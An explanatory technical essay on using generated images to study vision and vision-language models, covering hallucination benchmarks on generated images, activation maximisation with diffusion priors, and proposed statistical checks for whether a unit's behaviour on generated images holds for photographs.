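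The reported scores are enough to work out which errors increased, because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. If A is the accuracy and Y the share of "yes" answers, the model misses a fraction 1.5 − A − Y of the present objects and wrongly reports a fraction Y − A + 0.5 of the absent ones. The table applies these formulas to the two most accurate models, on questions whose absent objects were picked at random.

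| Model and images | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Present objects missed (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, photographs | 90.0 | 51.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, generated | 84.4 | 45.2 | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-VL, photographs | 86.1 | 38.1 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-VL, generated | 78.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 |

Nearly all the extra errors were "no" answers about objects in the original photograph, and neither model hallucinated many more objects. Gao and colleagues suggest that generated images contain cues unrelated to meaning that make the models less confident. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also have drawn the object badly, or left it out without the segmentation tool detecting the omission.

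The lower rate of "yes" answers doesn't hold for every model on AMBER, the second benchmark. Its existence questions all concern absent objects, so accuracy is the share of "no" answers. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.4% on generated images, which fits the pattern. But accuracy fell from 82.8% to 60.2% for the larger version of MiniGPT-4 and from 16.2% to 5.5% for the first version of LLaVA, so these models wrongly said "yes" more often.

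AMBER also has an image description task, where hallucinated objects did increase for generated images. The share of mentioned objects missing from the annotations rose from 7.2% to 12.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 6.8% to 10.0% for Qwen-VL, but hardly changed for mPLUG-Owl. All six models tested on AMBER also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects. Hallucinated objects tended to come early in descriptions of photographs but were spread more evenly in descriptions of generated images.

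All six models lost accuracy on questions about attributes, which cover the number, state and actions of objects. The loss ranged from 0.5 points for the smaller MiniGPT-4 to 11.7 for Qwen-VL. Results for relations between objects were mixed.

The correct answers come from annotations of the photographs. If Stable Diffusion adds a lamp to a room and the model mentions it, the lamp counts as a hallucination. The segmentation check removes some such images, but it can't show whether a dog is sitting or standing. Without a comparison between two photographs of similar scenes, the results don't separate the effects of generation and imperfect matching.

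Models can also be more accurate with generated images. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced concepts in text questions with images, and compared generated images with retrieved ones on 376 matched questions. Models were on average 4.6% more accurate with the generated images, probably because those showed the concept more clearly and with fewer distractions. The generator worked from the concept itself, while retrieval was limited to the nearest available picture. Gao and colleagues' test favours the photograph, because both the questions and the generated image derive from it.

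### Differences between image tokens

Gao and colleagues trace the extra errors to the projection module, and they compared two kinds by testing versions of MiniGPT-4 with and without a Q-former. A Q-former uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. In the version with a Q-former, both the image tokens and the model's results differed more between photographs and generated images.

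The second kind is a linear projection, which multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix. A version of LLaVA with a single linear layer had a gap of 6.41 points between photographs and generated images. A version with several layers had a gap of 4.35 points, and its tokens were also closer together.

These comparisons change the language model as well as the projection. The MiniGPT-4 version with the Q-former uses Vicuna, and the one without it uses Llama 2. The LLaVA version with several layers uses Vicuna, and the single-layer one uses Llama 2. The language model could therefore explain some or all of the difference in errors, but it can't by itself explain different distances between its input tokens.

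A linear projection can only enlarge or shrink a difference that already exists in the encoder. That difference could come from the images' content, so large distances between tokens don't imply a response to whether an image was generated or photographed.

### Later work and individual units

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication or reversal of either study. The closest follow-up, *Generative Ghost* (2025), found that text-to-video search also ranks generated videos higher, and that the preference grows as generated videos make up more of the training set.

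No published work seems to trace the search preference or the extra errors to particular units, attention heads or sparse features. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tests whether one attention head, a component that combines information from different patches, has a specific role in a vision transformer. The method adds generated images to a small set of real ones to make the test more sensitive, but it doesn't measure how the head's response differs between the two kinds of image.

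If a generated image scores higher than a photograph with the same caption, at least one of the 768 units at the end of the encoder has a different activation, but the score doesn't identify the unit or imply an offset. Suppose a unit's activation is positive on dogs and negative on cats, with an average of zero, and that dog captions give it a positive weight and cat captions a negative one. If its activation is multiplied by 1.2 on generated images and the other units are unchanged, every generated image scores higher with its own caption, but the unit's average is still zero and its label is still correct.

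If many images were scored against the same 768 captions, and the captions' vectors were linearly independent, the average scores would determine the average shift in every final unit. ResNet18's average outputs would similarly determine the average shift in each unit of its last hidden layer. Xu and colleagues report rankings for each image's own captions, which don't allow this calculation.

Willi and colleagues ran into a related problem when they split a detector built on CLIP's vectors into eight learned components. When they retrained the detector from different random starts, its overall direction stayed almost the same (similarity 0.96), but the individual components matched poorly, with an average similarity of 0.29 even with the best possible pairing. These components belong to the detector rather than to CLIP, but if the researchers had labeled one as the part that responds to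 clean framing, that label would have depended on the random start.

A vision-language model's answer depends on many image tokens and on how likely the language model is to give each answer based on the question alone. Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether a photograph contains a chair, but "no" for a generated image of a chair. The change could come from a chair unit that responds less to generated chairs. It could just as easily come from a unit for indoor scenes, if the language model is more likely to report chairs indoors.

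## Images optimised to excite a chosen unit

Most of the generated images discussed so far were made from a prompt, without using the activations of the unit under test. LINE uses a neuron's activations to decide which concept to try next, but not to adjust the image itself. In activation maximisation, researchers adjust an image until a chosen unit responds strongly. The method can reveal a preference that nobody thought to put in a prompt, but it can also introduce anything else that raises the activation, including patterns that no photograph contains.

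### Adjusting the pixels

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the basic procedure. For a unit with activation a(x) on image x:

1. Start with an image, often random noise.
2. Calculate how much a small change in each pixel value would raise or lower the activation. Together these slopes form the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the step size.
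4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Many small changes to an image can together have a large effect on a unit's activation. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1, and the activation rises or falls with each at a slope of 0.001. Changing one value from 0 to 1 alters the activation by only 0.001, but shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation increases it by about 1.5, and most people would not notice the difference in the image.

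Unrestricted optimisation tends to produce images that excite a unit without resembling anything it detects in photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) call these "fooling" images in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. A common remedy is to maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ is its weight. The penalty might grow with the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. But Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the resulting image then reflects the penalty as well as the unit's preference. Unusually smooth surfaces, for example, may come from the penalty alone.

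### Searching through a generator

Nguyen and colleagues replaced hand-written penalties with a generator G, which turns a list of numbers y into an image. They left G and the tested network unchanged and adjusted only y to maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where a is the chosen unit's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large y. G had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the hidden activations of CaffeNet, an early classifier. The search can return only images that G can produce, and G's tendency to produce some images rather than others is called its prior. The prior is meant to keep the search among realistic images, so that a higher activation has to come from recognisable content.

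Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion as the generator. To visualise a neuron, they proceed as follows:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion draws each object, and the one with the highest mean activation supplies the starting prompt.
2. Stable Diffusion turns a random latent into an image without adding new noise along the way. The image then depends only on the starting latent and the text vectors.
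3. The program calculates the gradient of the neuron's activation back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step.
4. It adjusts the starting latent and the text vectors, which can differ from one denoising step to the next, and generates the image again.

With seven or more steps, DiG-IN can adjust more numbers than there are pixel values in the finished image. At each step it adjusts two sets of text vectors, one for the prompt and one for an empty prompt, and each set holds 59,136 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adjusted vectors need not correspond to any text. Any protection against fooling images must come from what the denoising network and decoder tend to produce.

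Zhou and colleagues guide the image during generation, using a method that needs no prompt. At each denoising step, the method predicts the finished image, calculates which change to the noisy version would raise the unit's activation in response to that prediction, and adjusts the noisy version slightly in that direction.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to ordinary text-to-image generation by optimising the words of the prompt. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, and the search adjusts the model's input until the resulting prompt makes Stable Diffusion draw an image that excites the unit. The search cannot control pixels directly. But Zhou and colleagues argue that many learned features are hard to describe in words, so a search over prompts may miss them.

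### How a strong search defeats the prior

Zhou and colleagues aim to draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βa(x)),

where p(x) is the image's probability under the diffusion model and β sets how strongly the search favours high activation. With a small β, the prior dominates. With a large one, rare images can take over if the unit responds to them strongly enough.

Suppose one in 100 of a generator's ordinary pictures shows a volcano, and one in 10,000 has a faint texture but no volcano. The unit's activation is 8 on the volcano pictures, 12 on the textured ones and 1 on all others. The table shows what the search would return in this invented case.

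| β | Volcanoes (%) | Faint texture (%) | Everything else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 73.6 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 33.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 96.8 | less than 0.1 |

At moderate strength the search finds the right concept, but at high strength it returns almost only the texture. A constant offset would not affect which image the search chooses, but the search favours traces that vary in strength because it can strengthen them.

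Selecting photographs by activation also exaggerates a unit's response, as in the study of scene classifiers, but the details that happen to raise the response, such as a favourable angle, do occur in photographs.

Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with an older attack that doesn't use a diffusion model. They studied neurons that respond to the usual background of a class, such as sand for fiddler crabs and dry grass for prairie chickens. Each table cell shows the neuron's activation, followed by the classifier's confidence in the class in brackets.

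| Photograph | Unaltered | Raised by DiG-IN | Raised by the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first | 2.24 (0.93) | 5.74 (0.99) | 9.76 (0.00) |
| Fiddler crab, second | 1.31 (0.86) | 3.10 (0.95) | 10.06 (0.00) |
| Prairie chicken, first | 3.23 (0.87) | 5.88 (0.97) | 14.07 (0.62) |
| Prairie chicken, second | 3.28 (0.57) | 6.78 (0.80) | 14.51 (0.80) |

The older attack always reached the higher activation, but its images consist mostly of artificial patterns. For the crabs, the classifier's confidence fell to zero even though the sand neuron was at its most active. This neuron is in the last hidden layer, so its activation feeds directly into the class scores. The attack must have changed many other neurons as well.

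A diffusion prior doesn't guarantee images that look like photographs either. In another test, Augustin and colleagues searched for images that an adversarially trained classifier (one trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs) recognised but an ordinary classifier did not. The objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. In seven of the eight examples they show, the ordinary classifier's confidence fell from above 0.9 to 0.06 or less.

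### The unit's preference or the generator's

If an optimised image shows a whole, centred bird in natural colours, the unit may prefer such birds, or the generator may draw every bird that way. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered copies of the same photographs. For the first network they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then optimised images for the output units of all three networks, using the same generator as before.

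The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator's prior was weak enough for the images to reflect the units' preferences for these alterations.

The prior may still add something, despite this test. The alterations were large, and the researchers judged the results by eye. All three networks also had CaffeNet's architecture, and the generator produced worse images for networks with other architectures. The generator was also not a diffusion model, and a diffusion model's prior may be harder to override. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model.

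DiG-IN generated images for four "water" neurons in one ImageNet classifier, and the results offer some evidence that optimising for a unit can change what Stable Diffusion usually draws. The images for each neuron showed a different type of water. The neurons' mean activations ranged from 12.7 to 18.2 on their own images, but none averaged above 2.7 on images made for another. If Stable Diffusion had drawn its usual water each time, each neuron would have responded about equally to all four sets. The starting prompts may have contributed to the difference, though, and optimising each image for only one neuron probably exaggerates it; an ordinary photograph of a lake might excite two of the four.

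### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much optimised images help people predict a unit's behaviour. They used channels from Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, and made the images by optimising pixels directly, with penalties for unnatural results, rather than with a diffusion model.

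Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimised images and 92% when they were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants did the same task and were right 72% and 91% of the time. With only one example, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

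Photographs have an advantage here because the examples and the test images come from the same collection. Borowski and colleagues accept this because the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. The pairs also contrasted very high with very low activation, so two moderately exciting photographs would probably be harder to tell apart with either kind of example.

The optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, even though the researchers had picked photographs with high activation. When they stopped the optimisation at the level the photographs reached, the images had little contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful. Evidently, a pattern that people can't interpret can activate a channel as strongly as the photographs that activate it most.

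A diffusion prior seems to help with this problem. For each of 100 learned features of DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues matched the activation of their images to that of the four ImageNet photographs that excited the feature most. Human raters scored how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. The average was 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for images from a direct optimisation method and 1.95 for those from an earlier method that optimises prompts. But the raters saw only synthetic images and did not predict responses to photographs, so the study doesn't show whether diffusion guidance closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

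### Whether both kinds of image take the same path

An optimised image and a photograph can excite the same output unit through different hidden units. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this in Inception V1, using optimised images for its output units. In each layer they measured how similarly two images activate the units, using a rank correlation, and rescaled the result:

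similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_opt compares an optimised image with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of one class with each other, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the optimised image is processed like another photograph of its class, and 0 means it is processed no more like those photographs than a photograph of a different class is.

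The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where an image optimised for "cat" produced activations no closer to a cat photograph's than a pizza photograph did. It rose only in the last third. Different colours and textures could explain a mismatch in the earliest layers, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that a useful image should match photographs in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

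They also built networks that process photographs and optimised images along completely separate paths. One contains a small classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of image with 99.49% accuracy and switches a unit's input accordingly. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to excite it produces a picture of a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, the researchers added filters that are inactive on natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce these exact circuits, but they show that a unit's behaviour above its natural range can be unrelated to its behaviour within it.

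No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied this check to diffusion-guided images. *VITAL* (2025) addresses a related issue with a different method, optimising an image so that the distribution of activations in each of several layers matches that of real images. High similarity in those layers would be weaker evidence for *VITAL*'s images than for diffusion-guided ones, because *VITAL* optimises for something close to that similarity. Even for diffusion-guided images, Geirhos and colleagues' caveat applies that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient.

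### Confirming a hypothesis on photographs

Even a realistic optimised image shows only what activates a unit strongly. Two units could both respond most to the same picture of a smoking volcano, even if one responds more to ordinary mountains than to bonfires and the other does the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its most and least exciting images don't determine its response to others. They recommend using optimised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and combining them with real examples.

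Augustin and colleagues looked for mistakes in a CLIP model used as an ImageNet classifier by optimising images to make CLIP confident in a class while a second classifier was not. The results suggested that CLIP calls a plain waffle a "waffle iron" and a stone bridge a "steel arch bridge". They then searched a web collection for real images of waffles and arch bridges, and CLIP made the same errors on the examples they show, with confidence between 0.98 and 1.00. For "space bar", the optimised images showed the words against a starry background. CLIP's confidence was 0.99 or higher on those images but 0.81 and 0.40 on the two real ones.

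A handful of retrieved images can show that an error occurs, but not how common it is. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges, which gives an estimate for the bridge error.

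## Checking whether a result holds for photographs

The surest way to check a result from generated images is to repeat the test on photographs. Augustin and colleagues did this by searching a web collection for photographs of waffles and arch bridges. When some of the needed photographs don't exist, researchers can use the ones they have to check whether a unit responds the same way to generated images before relying on the generator for the rest.

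Most steps of such a check come from research on detectors or whole layers. Combining them to test single units is a proposal that still needs validation.

### The claim and its tolerance

An offset or gain change in a unit's responses can invalidate one claim about the unit without affecting another, so the researcher has to state the claim before choosing what to measure.

| Claim about photographs | What to compare across image types | Condition for transfer |
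|---|---|---|
| The unit responds more to volcanoes than to mountains | Direction of the difference | The difference is clearly above zero for both image types |
| The unit's lead for volcanoes is about 3 | Size of the difference | The difference changes by less than a set tolerance |
| The unit is active on volcanoes and inactive on mountains | Share of images above the threshold | Each share changes by less than a set tolerance |

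The tolerance should also be set before the results are known, because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who sets the limit afterwards. For *Déjà VAE*, a study of the traces that autoencoders leave in images, Pandey (2026) wrote down the expected results of several experiments before running them. The paper reports the predictions that failed and marks which explanations were found later.

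### A graded series from each photograph

A photograph and a text-to-image picture differ in many ways. Introducing these differences one at a time shows which of them affect the unit's response.

| Version | What changes from the row above | Likely cause of a jump in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | – | – |
| Photograph with the generated images' file handling | Size, cropping and compression | Sensitivity to file differences |
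| Autoencoder round trip | Encoding and decoding | Decoder marks or lost detail |
| Light image-to-image change | Added noise and some denoising | Texture from the denoising network, or small changes in content |
| Full text-to-image generation | Layout and objects, redrawn from a caption | Content mismatch, or more texture from the denoising network |

The control photographs go through the same series. If a step shifts the unit's responses to concept and control images by the same amount, it has added an offset. If the gap between those responses changes, the step has altered the unit's response to the concept.

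All the steps should use the same generator. Sen Sarma and colleagues used two, so their comparison between light changes and full generation varies both the method and the generator. Their results also show that the shift does not always grow along the series. A shift that appears at one step and disappears at the next suggests a defect in that step, such as garbled detail in small photographs.

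### File handling

Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, describe how mismatched image sizes biased an earlier detector. Its generated training images were all 256 pixels a side, while many of its photographs were larger. The training program cut random crops and resized them to 256 pixels, so it shrank some crops of photographs but only enlarged crops of generated images. The detector's prediction for an image changed when Rajan and colleagues resized it.

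Giving photographs the same dimensions as generated images doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result can depend on whether the photographs are shrunk or cropped. Pandey compared a detector trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies with one trained on 162,000 generated images. The first led by 4.4 percentage points when Pandey shrank the test photographs to the generated images' size, but trailed by 9.7 points when the photographs were crops of that size. Shrinking smooths a photograph, while cropping keeps the camera's fine detail but shows only a small part of the scene. A result about a unit should hold under both methods, or under two different amounts of shrinking if a crop would cut off the object.

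Compression is harder to equalise because most photographs are already JPEG files, and saving them as PNG doesn't remove the compression artefacts. Pandey saved every test image in the main comparisons as a JPEG at quality 95, which gives all the files the same final format but leaves some photographs compressed twice. Starting from large photographs helps because shrinking them weakens the block pattern from the first compression before the final save.

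If a unit's response jumps between the original photograph and the handled one, generation did not cause the change. The later steps can still be useful if they use the handled photograph as their baseline, but their results apply directly only to photographs handled in that way.

### Autoencoder round trip

Encoding a photograph and decoding it again isolates the decoder's marks because the copy keeps the photograph's content, size and shape. Rajan and colleagues trained a detector on such copies, and in one version of the training they also applied the same random crop to each photograph and its copy. A paired test of a unit should do the same.

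*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), an attempt to reproduce their work, found that photographs copied by a generator's autoencoder took on high-frequency features like those of the generator's own images, and that these features differed between autoencoders. This supports using the copies as a stand-in for the decoder's effect.

A copy also loses some detail, so a unit might respond less to it merely because it is blurrier. To control for this, Pandey blurs each photograph until the blurred version and the autoencoder copy have the same average squared pixel error relative to the original. Pandey's detector mistook 29.8% of degraded photographs for generated images when trained without these blurred photographs, compared with 5.0% when trained with them.

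The same control works for a unit. If the blurred photograph and the autoencoder copy lower its activation equally, lost detail is enough to explain the drop. If only the copy lowers it, artifacts from the decoder are the more likely cause.

The autoencoder has to be the exact one the generator uses. An image produced by an autoencoder's decoder changes very little when it goes through that autoencoder again, while a photograph changes more. Pandey measured this change in the activations of DINOv3 and set the threshold so that the test would flag 5% of photographs as generated. The official files for Stable Diffusion XL include two versions of its autoencoder with slightly different weights. The test flagged 7% of the model's images with one version and all of them with the other. Pandey identified the second version only after the first had failed, but the gap is too large to be chance.

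Researchers can use the same measurement to check their own set-up by passing some of the generator's images and some photographs, all at their original resolution, through the autoencoder they intend to use. The generated images should change much less than the photographs. If they don't, the autoencoder may be the wrong version.

A round-trip result from one layer doesn't hold for another. In DINOv3, the amount of change distinguished generated images from photographs with an AUC of 0.78 at layer 16, but only 0.52 at the final layer. DINOv2 and CLIP also showed a much weaker difference at the end of the network. If a final-layer unit passes the test, that is therefore weak evidence about units in the middle layers.

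However, the final layer retains some information. Detectors that Pandey trained on autoencoder copies recognised 50% of copies using DINOv3's final layer and 98% using its middle layers. These measurements use a whole layer's summary of the image, so they can't show which units respond. Pandey also didn't test a network trained with labels, such as an ImageNet classifier.

### Light changes and full generation

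The light image-to-image step adds noise to the photograph and lets the model remove it. In a standard diffusion model, the noisy image at time t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η,

where x is the photograph, η is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 0 to its maximum, T. A latent diffusion model applies the same formula to the photograph's latent.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, tested how much noise can be added to a photograph and then removed before its content changes. They did this with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared a ConvNeXt classifier's activations before and after. With a little noise, the early layers changed first and the class stayed the same. Near T/2, halfway through the diffusion process, the similarity of the output units dropped sharply because the pictures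 now showed something else. The new object could still have parts of the original, so a wolf might have eyes and ears like those of the leopard it replaced.

*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a later drop, at about 0.6T. Neither figure gives a safe setting for Stable Diffusion, because it adds noise to latents on its own schedule and follows a prompt. A researcher can instead raise the strength gradually on a trial set, record when a classifier's labels begin to change, and choose a setting well below that point. People should also check the pictures, because the tested object may change before the label does.

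An early-layer unit may respond differently to each new picture because the diffusion model has redrawn the grass. If the new grass has the same texture as real grass, these differences should average out over many pictures. A shift in the unit's mean response is therefore better evidence of an altered texture than a low similarity between the pictures in each pair.

Repeating the light step many times is not a good way to strengthen the traces, because it can move a network's activations away from those for the original photograph. This happened with ConvNeXt in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026). The later layers drifted most slowly when there was little noise, but all layers drifted quickly when there was a lot.

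Text-to-image generation replaces the whole scene, so the fair comparison is between the average response to many photographs and the average response to many generated images of the same content. If the jump comes only at this step, the first check is whether the object is present in the generated images, as large as in the photographs, and equally visible.

### Generated controls and separate photographs

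CoSy compares generated images of a concept with photographic controls, so a unit that responds differently to generated images in general can appear to respond to the concept. Generated controls would cancel any difference that all the generated images share. They add little work because one set can be used for every unit in a network. Their prompts should follow the same template as those for the concept. Kopf and colleagues found that close-up prompts suited a collection of objects and plainer prompts suited a collection of scenes. If the templates were mixed, a close-up of a volcano might be compared with wide views of other things, and the images would differ in framing as well as content.

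Photographic controls remain useful because a researcher who has both generated and photographic versions of the concept images and controls can measure the offset between the two types as well as the response to the concept.

Generated controls can inflate a standardised score if a unit's activation varies less across them than across photographic controls. If the standard deviation is 20% smaller, dividing by it makes the score 25% larger for the same gap in mean activation. Dividing the gaps for both generated images and photographs by the standard deviation of the photographic controls avoids this.

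The photographs used to choose units should not be used in the comparison. Otherwise regression to the mean will make responses to any second set of images look weaker, as it did even for JPEG copies in the study by Sen Sarma and colleagues. A simple solution is to split the photographs into three groups, using the first to choose and label the units and the other two as separate samples for the comparison.

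### Sham edits

Tests that edit a concept out of a photograph, like those by Bianchi and colleagues, need a different control, because any drop in activation could come from removing the concept or from redrawing the image.

A sham edit would separate the effect of redrawing the photograph from the effect of removing the concept. In a sham edit, the same model redraws the photograph with the same settings but keeps the concept in it. Suppose a volcano unit has an activation of 8 on the photograph, 7 after the sham edit and 1.5 after the volcano is removed (invented numbers). Redrawing accounts for a drop of 1, and removing the volcano accounts for the other 5.5. Comparing only the photograph and the removal edit would have attributed the full drop of 6.5 to removing the volcano.

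The sham edit has to disturb the picture about as much as the real one. If the program redraws only a marked region, the sham should replace the volcano in that region with a different one. A second sham, which removes something irrelevant of similar size, such as a cloud, tests whether the unit responds to any removal. Both edits need the same program, because some programs pass the rest of the picture through the decoder while others paste the original pixels back.

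Sham edits, which ask a model to change nothing in a picture, are a proposed way of testing units. They could underestimate the effect of redrawing, because the model may copy the picture more faithfully than it can fill the gap left by removing, say, a mountain.

### Agreement between two halves of the photographs

Generated images need to match photographs only as well as other photographs do. To measure that agreement for a unit, a researcher can split the photographs in half, calculate the unit's mean activation for each of, say, 30 kinds of content in each half, and correlate the two lists of means. The correlation between a list from photographs and one from generated images should approach this value, provided that every mean uses the same number of images.

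This ceiling can still be too generous to generated images, because they often vary less than photographs. Noise lowers the agreement between two halves of the photographs twice, once for each half. In a comparison between photographs and generated images, only one side has that much noise. The usual correction uses the agreement within both image types:

corrected agreement = r(photo, generated) / √(r(photo, photo) × r(generated, generated)).

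A corrected value near 1 means that the two types would agree almost perfectly if each mean came from an unlimited number of images.

The CLIP similarities that Bianchi and colleagues report between images of the same concept show how much this can matter. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to their averages over all 41 concepts.

| Generator | Real with real | Real with generated | Generated with generated | Corrected agreement |
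|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The generators seem to reach 91% to 95% of the ceiling for real images alone. The correction lowers that to between 84% and 88%. If the reported figures are averages over pairs of images, the corrected value is roughly the cosine similarity between the average real image and the average generated one in CLIP's space. It is only approximate because the correction should be made for each concept before averaging.

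Bianchi and colleagues used non-overlapping subsets to compare concept directions, but using them to compare a single unit's responses is a proposal. The correction also becomes unstable when results from the two halves of the photographs barely agree, and the test then needs more photographs before it can support any conclusion about generated images.

### A second generator

A result that depends on one generator's artifacts may disappear with another, so the test should use at least two generators with different autoencoders. Wukong and Stable Diffusion 1 use the same autoencoder, so switching between them wouldn't reveal a unit's sensitivity to its decoder. GLIDE and DALL·E 2 produce pixels without a latent autoencoder, which makes them useful for contrast, although their images are dated.

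If two generators give conflicting results for a unit, at least one of the results is misleading. Matching results may also be wrong, because the generators may share a bias. Many generators produce tidy, centred pictures, so a unit that responds to tidy, centred objects would lead to the same wrong conclusion with all of them.

### A worked example with two units

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher tests two units on photographs and generated images of volcanoes and mountains. She chose the units using separate photographs, and she processes all the image files the same way. Each photograph is matched with a generated image, giving 100 pairs for volcanoes and 100 for mountains. The concept effect is a unit's mean activation on volcanoes minus its mean activation on mountains.

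| Unit and images | Volcanoes | Mountains | Concept effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, photographs | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unit A, generated | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Unit A, change | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Unit B, photographs | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Unit B, generated | 4.2 | 5.4 | −1.2 |
| Unit B, change | −0.8 | +1.4 | −2.2 |

For unit A, the two changes average 0.8, which is the best estimate of the offset. Their difference is −0.4, which is the change in the concept effect.

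Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 for each content and image type, and the correlation within pairs is 0.5. The calculation is then:

1. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 4) = 2.
2. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each mean change is 2/√100 = 0.2.
3. The standard error of the difference between two mean changes is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28.
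4. The 95% interval for the change in the concept effect is −0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.28, or −0.95 to 0.15.

The interval for the offset is half as wide, from 0.52 to 1.08, so unit A clearly responds more to generated images overall.

The researcher had decided in advance that the concept effect could change by up to 1. The whole interval lies within that limit, so the size of unit A's preference transfers to photographs. An interval that merely included zero would not be enough to show this. With only ten pairs per content, the interval would run from about −2.2 to 1.4, which includes zero but also allows the effect to lose more than two-thirds of its size. With a limit of 0.5, even the larger test would be inconclusive. If the estimate stayed at −0.4, a conclusive test would need about 3,000 pairs per content.

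A threshold of 5 set using photographs doesn't transfer well to generated images. If the activations are normally distributed, unit A exceeds the threshold on 16% of mountain photographs but on 31% of generated mountains, so a researcher would find almost twice as many false alarms on generated images.

With only two contents, nobody can tell whether the change of −0.4 is a gain change or something specific to volcanoes or mountains. A gain of 0.87 and an offset of 1.4 fit unit A exactly, but other explanations would too. A third content can test this. For example, if beach photographs average 1, generated beaches should average about 2.3 if that gain and offset are right.

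Unit B responds more strongly to volcanoes than to mountains in photographs, by 1.0 (0.45 to 1.55), but more strongly to mountains in generated images, by 1.2 (0.65 to 1.75). Both intervals exclude zero, so this is a reordering, and the unit's label would depend on the type of image. A researcher who looked only at the average activation would miss the reordering, because the average rises by just 0.3.

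The graded series can suggest a cause. Suppose unit B's concept effect is 1.0 on the handled photographs, 0.9 after a round trip, 0.8 after a light change and −1.2 after full generation. The decoder is then unlikely to be the cause, and the researcher should look at the generated images. The generator may be drawing every mountain as a single cone-shaped peak. If prompts for mountain ranges restore the order, the generator is usable for this comparison, though the result should be confirmed on new images. Changing the prompts would not have helped if the order had already reversed after the round trip.

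The interval calculation assumes one generated image per photograph. Several generated versions of the same photograph wouldn't be independent. Pandey dealt with a similar problem by resampling photographs and keeping all the images linked to each one together. Testing many units also produces some errors by chance: with 64 units, about three of the 95% intervals would miss the true value.

### When few photographs exist

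Bashari and colleagues developed a way to set thresholds for conformal prediction from a few real examples and many synthetic ones. Ordinary conformal methods need at least 19 labelled examples to reach a 95% target without listing every label.

The method takes a threshold from the synthetic scores but keeps it between two limits. The limits are the real scores at two ranks, which depend on the number of real and synthetic examples. If the synthetic threshold falls outside these limits, the method uses the nearer limit instead. With very few real examples, there may be no upper limit.

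Because of these limits, the method guarantees a minimum success rate however unrealistic the synthetic images are. The minimum can be below 95%, and it holds only if the real examples are typical of the photographs the threshold will be applied to. Bashari and colleagues saw improvements with as few as 15 real examples.

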